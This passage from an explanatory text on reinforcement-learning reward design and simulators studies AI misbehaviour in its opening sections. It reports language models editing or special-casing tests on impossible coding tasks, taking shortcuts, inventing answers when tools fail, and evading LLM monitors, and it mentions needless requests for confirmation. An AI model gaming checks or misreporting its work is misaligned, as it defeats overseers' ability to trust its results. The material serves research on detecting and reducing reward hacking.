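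The instructions gave the description priority over the tests, prohibited changes to the tests, and required the model to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. Any pass therefore means the model broke the task's rules, so the ideal score is zero. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others left them unchanged and wrote code that handled them as special cases.

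A pass doesn't prove that the model meant to cheat. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 justified the wrong behaviour as compatibility with older versions of the software, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. A reward function would give it full marks either way.

Three changes to the set-up reduced the cheating:

- Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems from 92 percent to 1 percent. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the strict wording had a much smaller effect, lowering the rate from 66 to 54 percent.
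- Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Letting them read the tests without changing them preserved their performance, though it left some ways of cheating open.
- Giving the models a way to end the task by flagging it for a human cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54 to 9 percent, and o3's from 49 to 12. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

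Under the original instructions, the models were already supposed to stop, but every failure triggered another request for a submission, so stopping did not end the task. Once stopping was an available action, the two OpenAI models mostly used it.

A developer might instead use a second model to detect cheating and withhold reward for it. Zhong and colleagues tested two Claude models as monitors, which caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench. Training with such a monitor would still reward a large share of the cheating on realistic tasks like those in SWE-bench.

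### Shortcuts when an honest solution exists

*ImpossibleBench* does not show how models behave when a task can be solved honestly. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models longer tasks, such as analysing logs or speeding up a program, that all had honest solutions. The environment also allowed shortcuts, such as skipping a required check, inventing an intermediate result or reading files meant for the grader. A program outside the sandbox checked the results, and logs recorded whether the model had used a shortcut, so a run could count as both correct and dishonest.

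Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero took them in 13.9 percent of runs. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial text training as R1-Zero, took them in only 0.6 percent. After that initial training, their developers trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero took shortcuts more often than V3 in all four types of task.

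The comparison doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused R1-Zero to cheat, because V3 was also trained on example answers that R1-Zero never saw, and these may have discouraged shortcuts. Thaman calls the comparison observational for this reason. A cleaner test would start from one model and vary only the reinforcement learning, ideally by training one copy on tests that can be cheated and another on tests that can't.

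Thaman also ran the models in a hardened environment, which protected the files used for grading, gave the models access to fewer files, checked each step and varied the intermediate results. The share of runs with shortcuts fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. A simple average of the 13 models' published shortcut rates is 4.6 percent rather than 6.5, but the reduction is large on either baseline.

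Hardening changes the environment without changing the reward for honest work. It can be as simple as restricting network access. METR had to throw out several of its 2025 runs because the agent had come across the original human solution online. Thaman's sandbox had no network access.

All 13 models took more shortcuts on harder versions of the tasks, where an honest solution needed a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from zero to 1.8 percent, though Sonnet's increase is too small to be reliable by itself. In *ImpossibleBench*, models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. The two findings are compatible, because extra work makes an honest solution less attractive only when one exists. The *ImpossibleBench* tasks have no honest solution, so a simpler task mainly makes it easier to find a way round the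 tests.

### Rewarding a model for reporting what is missing

If hardening closes every shortcut in an impossible task, every attempt earns 0. Because the reward is constant, the model learns neither to cheat nor to report that the task is impossible.

The same difficulty arises in training a model to respond well when a browsing tool fails or a user forgets to attach an image. If every tool works throughout training, no reward can favour a model that would admit a failure over one that would make up an answer, just as no reward on the open square can teach the discs to duck behind a wall. A bonus for writing "the tool is broken" would differ between responses, but it would reward only false reports. Simulated tools that invent plausible replies can make the problem harder to notice, because the model never sees an error.

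The developer therefore has to create failures deliberately. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-5's reasoning version partly on tasks that it could not complete, and rewarded it for admitting this. Some coding tasks needed a network connection or hardware that the sandbox lacked. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the tools, made them return error codes or removed something essential from the user's request. Because the developer knows which tools it has disabled, the reward can depend on whether the model's report is true.

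The table combines results from that card and from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2. It gives the percentage of responses from each model's reasoning version that counted as deceptive. In the missing-image tests, the questions are about a chart the model did not receive.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47 | 17 | 17.6 | 25.6 |
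| Browsing tool returns errors | 61 | 11 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Missing image | 87 | 9 | – | – |
| Missing image, strict answer format | – | – | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| Missing image, lenient answer format | – | – | 34.1 | 54 |

The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 would be expected if the training worked, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the first three tests closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, a public set of questions that have no proper answer, the rate of correctly declining to answer rose only from 44 percent for o3 to 53 percent for GPT-5. The tendency to admit failure may therefore have carried over only partly to other kinds of questions.

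GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 when images were missing. OpenAI attributes part of this to instructions such as "Only output an integer". A model that follows this instruction has no way to report that the image is missing. A developer who wants to reward honesty here has to decide which instruction takes priority and include such conflicts in training. The format can't be the whole explanation, because the deception rate also rose from 34.1 to 54 percent with lenient formats. In the coding tests, GPT-5.2 sometimes tried to build a missing codebase from scratch, which OpenAI considers arguably benign. In ordinary use, its measured deception rate was 1.6 percent, down from 7.7 percent for GPT-5.1.

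Training also needs tasks that the model can complete. Suppose a correct solution earns 1, and an admission of failure earns 1 if the task is impossible and 0 if it isn't. The model estimates that the task is impossible with probability b. If it is possible, the model solves it with probability p. If it is impossible, a made-up answer fools the grader with probability c. Admitting failure then earns more than trying if

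b > (1 − b)p + bc

With p = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the model should admit failure when b is above about 0.38. If every training task is possible, b is 0 and admitting failure is never the better choice. If every task is impossible, b is 1 and the model should learn to give up at once, even when its tools work after training. If made-up answers always fool the grader, c is 1 and admitting failure is again never the better choice, however many broken tools the environment contains.

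Models can also stop too readily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* repeats the tests for deceptive behaviour and adds one for unnecessary requests for confirmation, which the company had already seen in GPT-5.1. The card does not link these requests to the training on impossible tasks. But a developer who rewards admissions of failure can guard against stopping too readily by using each question twice, once with its image and once without, so that the model has to check whether the image is there.

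## Building the mechanic, dropping the reward or training elsewhere

If the simulator lacks a mechanic that a behaviour needs, the designer can build it, or drop the reward and record that the behaviour is untrained. If the mechanic exists but part of it is wrong or uncertain, the designer can keep the agent away from that part, or vary it at random so that no policy can rely on it. The designer may also be able to train the behaviour in a more faithful simulator or on real data.

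For the disc fight, building the mechanic is the obvious choice because the designer can invent simple rules for walls and healing. A mechanic that has to match something real, such as friction or another driver, is much harder to build.

### Walls as line segments

Let each wall be a line segment with ends C and D. A disc at A can see an enemy at B if they are within 10 units of each other and no wall crosses the segment from A to B. To test for a crossing, the simulator works out on which side of a line a point lies:

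side(P, Q, R) = (Q_x − P_x)(R_y − P_y) − (Q_y − P_y)(R_x − P_x)

The result is positive if R is to the left of someone walking from P to Q, negative if R is to the right, and zero if R is on the line. The wall blocks the view if its ends lie on opposite sides of the line of sight and the two discs lie on opposite sides of the wall:

side(A, B, C) × side(A, B, D) < 0 and side(C, D, A) × side(C, D, B) < 0

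Suppose a disc is at (0, 0), an enemy is at (8, 0), and a wall runs from (4, −1) to (4, 3). The four values are −8, 24, 16 and −16, so the wall hides the disc. If the disc moves to (0, −4), the line of sight passes under the wall and the enemy can see the disc, even though it is further away. Breaking line of sight is therefore no longer the same as retreating.

If one of the products is zero, the line of sight may just touch the end of a wall. The simulator should count this as blocked, because otherwise discs could shoot through a corner where two walls meet. It needs a separate check when all four points lie on one line. Applying the same test to the path from a disc's old position to its new one stops discs from jumping through thin walls.

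The discs also have to observe the walls, for example by receiving the positions of the ends of every wall within 10 units. On a single fixed map they might learn only that one spot is safe, so the designer should vary the map and keep some maps for testing. Hawili, Altmann and colleagues (2026) do this in *MARL-BattleGrounds*, using a simulator for teams of up to five in which obstacles block both sight and attacks. They designed 52 maps and held ten out of training.

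### A heal that costs a shot

Suppose a shot does 8 damage. The designer adds an action that restores 10 health, up to the maximum of 100, to a living ally within 5 units. A disc that heals can't fire in the same step, and it can heal only once every 5 steps. The simulator stores each disc's cooldown, the time left before it can heal again, and includes it in the disc's observation.

Without the cooldown, healing would be too strong. Five enemies firing at one disc do 40 damage per step, and its four allies could restore all 40, so the disc would never die. With the cooldown, the four allies restore only 8 per step on average.

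Whether a heal is worth the lost shot depends on the situation. If one enemy is firing at an ally, 10 extra health lets the ally survive one or two more shots, so the ally gains one or two shots for the one the healer gave up. If two enemies are firing, the extra health lasts less than a step on average, and the healer would usually do better to shoot. A healer behind a wall with no enemy in sight gives up nothing by healing. A policy has to tell these situations apart, and the discs' observations give it enough information to do so.

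Hawili and colleagues handle the trade-off between healing and shooting differently. Only one of their five classes, the Priest, can heal, and it can't deal damage. The Priest therefore never faces that trade-off, but it still has to decide whom to heal, and its team has to protect it.

The table shows what each addition to the disc fight requires and which behaviours it lets a designer reward. It assumes eight walls. The cone of vision in the last row comes from OpenAI's hide-and-seek simulator.

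| Addition | New data | Extra work per step | Behaviours that become rewardable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls stop movement | 16 wall ends | 80 crossing tests | Going round obstacles, blocking a gap |
| Walls stop shots and sight | None | 360 crossing tests | Taking cover, breaking line of sight at any distance |
| Healing | A cooldown for each disc | A few range checks and additions | Healing, withdrawing to be healed |
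| Cone of vision | A direction for each disc | 90 angle checks | Ambush, attacking from behind |

Walls alone don't make an ambush possible, because a wall that hides one disc from another also hides the second from the first. The cone of vision removes this symmetry. *TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026), a battle simulator with a heal action, uses both a cone and bushes. A unit in a bush is invisible to enemies outside it until it attacks or is attacked. The simulator reads terrain from a configuration, so a designer can add or remove a bush without changing the code.

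The 440 crossing tests take roughly 13,000 arithmetic operations per step, far more than the open square needs but few for a graphics processor. *MARL-BattleGrounds* runs 50,000 steps per second on one graphics card with 1,024 games in parallel. SMAX, which has neither healing nor cover, reached 2.7 million steps per second with 10,000 games in parallel. The hardware and the games differ, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to healing and cover.

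Simulation takes up only part of the training time. Hawili and colleagues train at about a million steps per minute. If the simulator ran at 50,000 steps per second, it would take 20 seconds of that minute, so even an infinitely fast simulator would shorten training by only about a third.

### Whether cover needs a reward of its own

Once walls stop shots, the bonus for winning already rewards using cover. In the open, five enemies can kill a disc with 100 health in 3 steps, but at a corner where only one can see it, the disc lasts 13 steps and can return fire throughout. Teams that fight from corners should therefore win more often and learn to use cover without a separate reward, just as OpenAI's hiders learned to use boxes without any reward for touching them.

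A separate reward for cover could lead discs to stay behind a wall when they should attack. Even without one, the scoring can reward hiding. *MARL-BattleGrounds* gives a team 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and a game still unfinished after 300 steps is a draw. A team that expects to win 30 percent of its games and lose the rest averages −0.4, so it would score better by hiding until time runs out. To discourage this, the game gives two points instead of one for killing an enemy in the strip where that enemy's team starts.

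The win bonus may still come too rarely for a team to learn from it, since the team has to use cover by chance in fights it goes on to win. The strongest learning algorithm that Hawili and colleagues tested lost to all three scripted opponents after 40 million steps, but won 579 of 600 games against them after 250 million. The agents may have won these games without using cover. No system won from any of the eight nearly lost positions that the researchers built to test ten skills, including the tactical use of obstacles.

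If discs never learn to use cover, a designer can add a potential-based bonus for using it or start training on easier maps. The first 12 maps in *MARL-BattleGrounds* introduce the types of obstacles step by step.

### Leaving a behaviour untrained

Building the mechanic isn't worthwhile if the agent will never need the behaviour. If the discs are meant for a game without medics, the designer can delete the healing bonus and lose nothing. The designer should write down that healing is untrained, so that a developer who later adds medics doesn't assume the discs have been trained to use them.

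Sometimes ordinary code can supply the behaviour. A script could make a disc heal any ally below 30 health whenever no enemy is in sight, leaving the policy to learn only movement and shooting. But if the script doesn't run during training, the policy can't learn to bring wounded discs within healing range.

### Jakobi's minimal simulations

A designer whose simulator has to match a real robot can't model everything about it, and Jakobi (1997) argues in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* that this isn't necessary. He evolved small neural networks to control robots by repeatedly scoring a population of networks in simulation and producing new ones from the best. The score, called fitness, serves as the reward.

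Jakobi divides a simulation into two parts. The base set consists of the interactions between the robot and the world that the behaviour needs, such as how the wheels respond to the motors. Everything else is an implementation aspect, which is there only because the program must return some value. He claims that a controller will work on the real robot if it depends on nothing outside the base set and tolerates the simulator's errors in modelling it.

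To get such controllers, the designer varies the implementation aspects so widely that no controller can score well by relying on them, and varies the base set slightly, by about as much as the model might be wrong.

The variation has to come between trials. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and two colleagues had added more noise to every trial than the real robot has, and some controllers learned to exploit the noise and failed on the robot. In the disc fight, suppose the heal restores between 5 and 15 health. If the simulator draws a new amount for every heal, the average over 20 heals will be within about 1.3 of 10 in most fights, so a policy can rely on an average of 10. If it draws one amount for the whole fight, some fights will have weak healing throughout, and the policy has to handle them.

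Jakobi's first experiment used a Khepera, a wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across. It drove up a corridor, passed a light on one side and had to turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulator had two separate straight corridors instead of a T-junction. When the robot reached the end of the first, the program placed it in the middle of the second, facing the wall. The wall behind the robot was continuous where the real maze has an opening, so the program made the sensors' readings of that stretch unreliable, sometimes high, sometimes low and sometimes random. The program also varied the corridor width between 13 and 23 centimetres.

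The simulator needed only about 300 lines of code, and a run took about four hours. Jakobi tested one of the resulting controllers on the real robot in corridors 11, 18 and 23 centimetres wide, and it succeeded in all 60 trials. The narrowest corridor was outside the range used in training.

In the second experiment, a robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square, under lamps that flashed at different rates. Jakobi modelled hardly anything about the light. A simulated camera pixel returned a value from 0 to 13 if it pointed at the black wall, and 14 or 15 if it pointed at a white shape. The pattern of values within those ranges changed from trial to trial. Pixels pointing at the floor or ceiling could return any value. The controller succeeded in 98 of 100 real trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left.

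Controllers that other researchers had evolved on the real robot managed about 80 percent under steady light and failed completely under the flashing lamps. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simulator, because Jakobi also changed the type of network after the original type repeatedly failed to learn in his simulation. In both experiments, the real-world results come from a single controller. They show that a very crude simulator can be enough, but not how often the method works.

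Jakobi also warns that implementation aspects can be hard to spot and that too much variation may prevent any controller from learning. The designer also has to include enough in the base set, as Jakobi did in both of his simulators. The T-maze simulator had no junction, but it had the light, the corridor walls and the choice between left and right. Varying the disc simulator would not add a heal that it lacks. If it gave discs health at random moments, their health would rise, but not because of anything they did.

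Robotics researchers now call this kind of variation domain randomisation, and it doesn't always need to cover the full range of error. Antonova and Cruciani varied friction by only 10 percent when they trained their tool-swinging robot, but the policy still succeeded in 40 percent of tests with friction changed by 250 to 500 percent. *From Abstraction to Reality* (2025), which describes a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, warns that randomisation and similar methods usually assume a small gap between simulation and reality, and that even the most advanced simulators don't meet this assumption.

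### Keeping the agent where the simulator is right

Jakobi later built a simulator for an eight-legged robot with sixteen motors. In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, he explains that the robot's movement is hard to predict when its legs clash, pull in different directions or let its belly drag on the ground. A robot that walks well does none of these things, so he modelled only good walking and subtracted fitness whenever the robot was unstable or its belly touched the ground.

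Even the model of walking was physically wrong, because a leg in the air could still move the robot forward or back, though it contributed less the higher it was. To move fast, a controller therefore had to lift the legs swinging the wrong way and press down the ones that were pushing, as a real walking robot does.

Jakobi reports that the controllers walked and avoided obstacles on the real robot. He gives no measurements, because the robot had no sensors to record its leg positions. In some runs, a bug applied the penalty for instability at random, but evolution still produced controllers that worked on the robot. That penalty may therefore have been unnecessary.

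This approach works only if the desired behaviour doesn't require the states that the simulator gets wrong. A designer could penalise discs for entering a corner where the physics engine might push them through a wall, as long as they can take cover elsewhere. If every useful hiding place is in such a corner, the designer has to repair the walls.

### When a simpler simulator transferred better

In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) tested whether a more realistic simulator is always better for four-legged robots that had to find their way to a given point in an unfamiliar building. They used models of three robots, the A1, the AlienGo and Spot, in two simulators, Habitat and iGibson.

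Every second, the policy received a depth image and set the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds. In the detailed version of each simulator, a controller turned this command into forces at the leg joints, and a physics engine calculated the result 240 times per second. The simple version moved the robot directly to where the command would take it, or left it in place if it would hit something there.

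The researchers then tested policies on a real Spot in a furnished 325-square-metre lobby. They ran three policies of each kind on five routes, for 15 runs per kind. The table gives averages. SPL, shown in percent, is the score that also accounts for route length. A near-collision means the robot came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle.

| Training | Success (%) | SPL | Commands per run | Near-collisions per run |
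|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed physics, iGibson | 67 | 46.6 | 76.8 | 12.9 |
| Detailed physics, Habitat | 40 | 28.2 | 107.9 | 41.2 |
| Simple motion, Habitat | 100 | 82.7 | 26.4 | 3.1 |
| Simple motion with measured error, Habitat | 100 | 88.8 | 22.7 | 2.8 |

With only 15 runs, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent. But the simple version also did better across 1,100 simulated episodes, even when the test used detailed physics. On the A1 robot in iGibson, for instance, policies trained with simple motion succeeded in 62.1 percent of episodes, compared with 24.2 percent for those trained with detailed physics.

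Truong and colleagues give two reasons. The first is speed. In one comparison, the policy got 500 million steps of practice in three days with the simple version, but only 50 million in seven days with the detailed one. The second is that policies learned the peculiarities of the detailed physics. The success rate of an A1 policy trained with detailed physics in Habitat fell from 49.8 to 22.3 percent in iGibson, although both simulators use the same physics engine. The experiments don't separate the two effects, because policies trained on simple motion nearly always had far more practice, but the distinction hardly matters to a designer with a fixed computing budget.

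The result is consistent with the rule that a simulator must contain what a behaviour consists of. The simple version had walls that stopped the robot, depth images in which it could see them, and commands that moved it. It left out the forces in the legs, but the policy never controlled those. On the real Spot, the manufacturer's software moved the legs. That software's code isn't public, so the detailed version simulated a different controller, and part of its extra detail was wrong for this robot.

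The simple simulation would be useless for rewarding Spot for keeping its footing on a wet floor, because the simulated robot can't slip. Truong and colleagues themselves say that tasks such as low-level walking and skilled handling of objects need high-fidelity simulators.

Simulating errors in how the robot followed speed commands did help. The researchers measured the difference between commanded and actual speed on the real robot 6,000 times and added matching random errors to the simple simulator. The success rate was already 100 percent, but the routes became more efficient. Navigation simulators also need realistic collisions. When Habitat let robots slide along walls, its scores predicted the real robot's performance poorly.

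### Which details recent studies found to matter

Later work also suggests that the useful kind of fidelity depends on the task. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. More realistic rendering consistently raised their success on a real robot. Replacing extreme settings for gravity, friction and bounce with realistic ones also helped, but less.

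This study and *Rethinking Sim2Real* varied different things, so their results may not conflict. The arm's policy chooses its actions from colour images, so unrealistic images affect every decision. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) warns that policies trained on poor simulated images can do much worse on real robots.

Realistic images may still not be enough for a policy to work on a real robot. In *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Ultrasound Scanning* (2026), a policy steered an ultrasound probe using the probe's images. A policy that steers by feedback depends on how the image changes as the probe moves, which a single image can't show. When the researchers altered those changes in the simulator, while keeping a standard measure of image realism about the same, the real robot did worse. With a simulator built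 to get the changes right, the policy succeeded in 97.5 percent of 400 real trials.

For a boat that collects floating waste, modelling how the boat responded to commands helped more than refining the noise in its observations. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) cautions against generalising from this result. It recommends finding out which errors most affect the policy, modelling those in more detail, varying minor factors slightly and testing repeatedly on the water.

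### Training on a richer simulator or on real data

A designer who can't build a mechanic may be able to train agents in a game that already has it. Of the 16 benchmarks and games that Hawili and colleagues compared with their own, only Dota 2 and Honor of Kings Arena have full cover that blocks sight. Both also have healing, but training in them takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's Dota 2 agents trained for ten months on large computing clusters, and the experiments with Honor of Kings Arena used between 128 and 2,048 processor cores. A policy trained in another game may also fail in the designer's own, as agents trained in SMAClite did when their developers moved them to SMAC.

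For robots, the alternative to simulation is real data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that a recording of a real robot reflects friction, delay and looseness in the joints even if nobody has measured them. It describes real data as hard to replace where success depends on contact, on soft materials or on motors that simulators model badly. For walking, real data is no longer always hard to replace, since policies trained entirely in simulation, with random variation and a learned model of the motors, now routinely work on real legged robots.

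Real data is scarce, so designers often mix it with simulated data. Another survey with the same main title, *Physical AI* (2026), reports that this requires enough simulated data and a suitable ratio between the two, but not an exact replica of the real scene. The designer should still set some real trials aside for testing, because they can't verify a simulator's accuracy with the recordings used to adjust it, or certify a policy with the trials used to select it.

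The table matches each kind of gap with a choice and gives an example from the disc fight.

| What the designer finds | Choice | In the disc fight | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mechanic is missing and its rules are simple | Build it | Add walls and a heal | Agents may farm the new mechanic |
| The mechanic is missing and the agent won't need the behaviour | Drop the reward and record the behaviour as untrained | Delete the healing bonus for a game without medics | Someone may later use the agent where it does need the behaviour |
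| Reliable code can already perform the behaviour | Leave it to that code and simulate its effects | Let a script decide when to heal | The policy can't improve on the script |
| The simulator is wrong only in states that good behaviour avoids | Keep the agent out of them | Penalise entering a faulty corner | The penalty may also discourage useful actions nearby |
| The mechanic works but its exact values are uncertain | Vary them between episodes | Draw a new heal amount for each fight | With too much variation, no policy learns |
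| The behaviour depends on something too complex to model | Train in a more faithful simulator or on real data | Train against people to learn how they react to a lure | Training is slow and expensive, and some real trials must be kept for testing |

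## Testing a reward before and after training

A designer who has added healing to the disc fight, along with a bonus for it, still has to check that the bonus actually rewards healing. They could train a policy and watch what it does, but they can find some faults before training, with less compute.

### Scoring scripted policies

Before training, the designer writes a few short policies by hand, runs each one in the simulator and adds up its reward. One performs the intended behaviour, one fakes it and one does nothing. If the policy that performs the behaviour doesn't score highest, the reward is wrong and a better learning algorithm won't help.

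Suppose that, as before, each heal restores 10 health, there is one heal every 5 steps, and each shot does 8 damage, but shots can now also hit allies. One candidate reward is the stand-in, which gives 0.02 for each step near a wounded ally. The other gives 0.005 for each point of health the disc restores. Both add 1 for winning. The table uses invented fights and ignores the discount.

| What the scripted disc does | Steps near a wounded ally | Health restored | Result | Closeness reward | Restored-health reward |
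|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heals wounded allies while its team fights | 40 | 100 | Win at step 60 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Stays beside a wounded ally and never heals | 180 | 0 | Time runs out | 3.6 | 0 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | Loss | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps shooting an ally and healing it | 200 | 400 | Time runs out | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The closeness reward already fails with the script in which the disc never heals. The reward for restored health passes with the first three scripts, so a designer who tested only those would have approved it. It fails with the last script, in which the disc shoots its ally 51 times, removing 408 health, and heals it 40 times, restoring 400, while its team avoids the last enemy.

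Subtracting health lost to friendly fire would cut that disc's reward to −0.04. The designer should next script a disc that sends its ally into enemy fire and then heals it. Potential-based shaping on the allied team's health removes the gain from both tricks.

The designer should also score the scripts with the discount used in training. If the healer in the table heals every 5 steps from step 10 to step 55, a discount of 0.99 reduces its total to 0.92 and the ally-shooter's to 0.85. The reward now seems to pass, but it fails again if the ally-shooter's team kills the last enemy on step 200, which raises the ally-shooter's total to 0.98. Scripted policies can prove that a reward is wrong, but a reward that passes may still be wrong, because the designer may not have thought of the best fake.

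They also can't show whether an agent will learn the behaviour. That limit helps diagnose failures, because it separates a bad reward from a hard learning problem. Huck and colleagues gave their simulated worker a reward of between 100 and 200 for a collision, which ended the episode, and at most 1 for each step near the moving robot. Scoring two example workers, one that collides and one that steps in and out of the robot's path, would have shown whether the reward favoured stepping in and out or the agent had merely failed to find a collision. They found the problem during training, where it sometimes stalled the simulation completely. The corrected reward cut running times by 19 to 61 percent.

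### Driving rewards that favour a crash

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2022), Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied a similar test to published rewards. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail. For nine of those ten, they could calculate the total reward for a car that stays parked and for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crashing car the higher total.

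A car can score higher by crashing than by staying parked if the reward for its progress before the crash exceeds the penalty for crashing. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 3 points for a collision. A car that crashes halfway gets 5 − 3 = 2, while a parked car gets 0.

A larger penalty corrects the order but may still tolerate far too many crashes. Knox and colleagues look for the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked score the same:

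G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

With a penalty of 15, a crash scores −10 and a success 10, so p is 0.5, and the reward would favour driving over parking for any car that completes more than half its trips. A car that completes exactly half crashes once every 15 kilometres on average. Under these assumptions, driving and parking always tie when the number of kilometres per crash equals the penalty, so a designer who wants at least a million kilometres per crash needs a penalty of a million.

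None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. One was for a racing game, so the comparison is unfair to it. The calculations also leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training.

These two comparisons are among the eight checks in the table. Failing any of the first five means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

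| Check | What to look for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Extra reward for a way of driving, with no guarantee that it leaves the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping; none of the 8 studied in detail discussed a guarantee |
| Order of preference | A worse trip that scores higher | 7 of 9 favoured the crash |
| Risk tolerance | A gamble that people would refuse | All 9 too tolerant |
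| Loopholes | Bad learned behaviour that the reward encourages | No catastrophic cases |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters but doesn't affect the reward | All 10 lacked at least one |
| Redundant attributes | The same outcome counted twice | No count given |
| Trial and error | A reward tuned until the agent did well | All 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | No full account of the reward, discount, ending conditions or step length | 9 of 10 |

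To find missing attributes, Knox and colleagues listed what matters in driving: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. The ten rewards covered progress, time and collisions most often. Knox and colleagues call their judgements about what each reward covers highly subjective. A penalty on acceleration, for example, might partly cover both fuel and comfort.

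Their remedy is to add the missing attributes to the reward, but this works only if the simulator computes them. Comfort is fairly easy to add, since any simulator that stores speeds can compute jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. But if the simulated streets have no cyclists, a penalty for frightening them is always zero. The designer therefore needs to check that both the reward and the simulator represent each attribute.

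Comparing two scripted policies that differ in only one attribute can also show whether the reward accounts for that attribute. If a smooth trip and a jerky one with the same route, duration and fuel use earn the same reward, the reward is missing comfort.

### Experts tuning rewards by trial and error

Few designers seem to score examples in this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 people who had designed a reward within the past year. Twenty-two had refined theirs by trial and error. Eighteen had judged their rewards by watching the trained agent, and only two by scoring example trajectories. Seven had seen an agent exploit a loophole.

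They then watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, design a reward in a one-hour session. The task was a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty on each step. It should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. Each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty.

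When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the final rewards led to a correct best policy. When they were in opposite corners, only 47 percent did, so 53 percent of the participants submitted a reward that failed in at least one layout. On the smaller grid, the walk from water to food takes 3 steps in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest. An agent that has just drunk has about a 73 percent chance of finishing the short walk before it gets thirsty, but only a 39 percent chance of finishing the long one. If the reward also gives points for not being thirsty, staying at the water can then be the better choice.

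One participant reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be only hungry than only thirsty. The resulting reward gave 1 for the best state, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for the worst. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever, which running a script that never leaves the water would have shown in seconds. Booth and colleagues found that 83 percent of participants ranked states this way, while only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time.

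Participants also overfitted their rewards, tuning them to one learning set-up at the expense of others. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 (68 percent) had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "clearly better" was fairly low, at an average of 4 more fed steps per episode, and each participant had three chances to cross it, one per algorithm. Some gaps were much larger. With one algorithm, one participant's discarded reward produced about 28 fed steps per episode, while the submitted reward produced 0.2.

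In a separate experiment without participants, Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. Changing the discount from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking (rank correlation 0.07). Each reward's average came from only ten training runs, so noise probably explains part of the low correlation. But when the researchers retrained agents 1,000 times with some of the most affected rewards, the differences remained. With one reward, agents were fed for between 2 and 10 steps per episode at a discount of 0.99, and between 43 and 51 at 0.8.

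A designer who judges a reward only by the trained agent is also judging the algorithm and its settings. The scores a reward gives scripted behavior depend on the discount but not on the algorithm. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to state the task and one to help the agent learn, so that the designer can tune the second without changing the first. Knox and colleagues also accept changes to the first if the designer has learned something new about what they want by watching an agent.

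### Setting an alarm for training

Before starting the run, the designer calculates the most an honest policy could earn. Suppose scripted teams that try to win never need more than 80 steps. A disc can heal at most 16 times in 80 steps, restoring 160 health, so the most it can earn honestly is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The disc that shoots and heals its ally earns 2.0, which is above this limit and would set off the alarm.

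Whether the alarm goes off depends on how carefully the designer calculates the ceiling. If the designer had allowed for healing throughout all 200 steps, the ceiling would have been 3 and the disc would have stayed below it. A disc that shot its allies less often could also stay below 1.8. Comparing the logged totals for health restored and health removed by enemies gives a tighter limit, because a disc that never shoots its allies can't restore more than enemies have removed. The disc that shoots its allies restores 400 health, though enemies may have removed hardly any.

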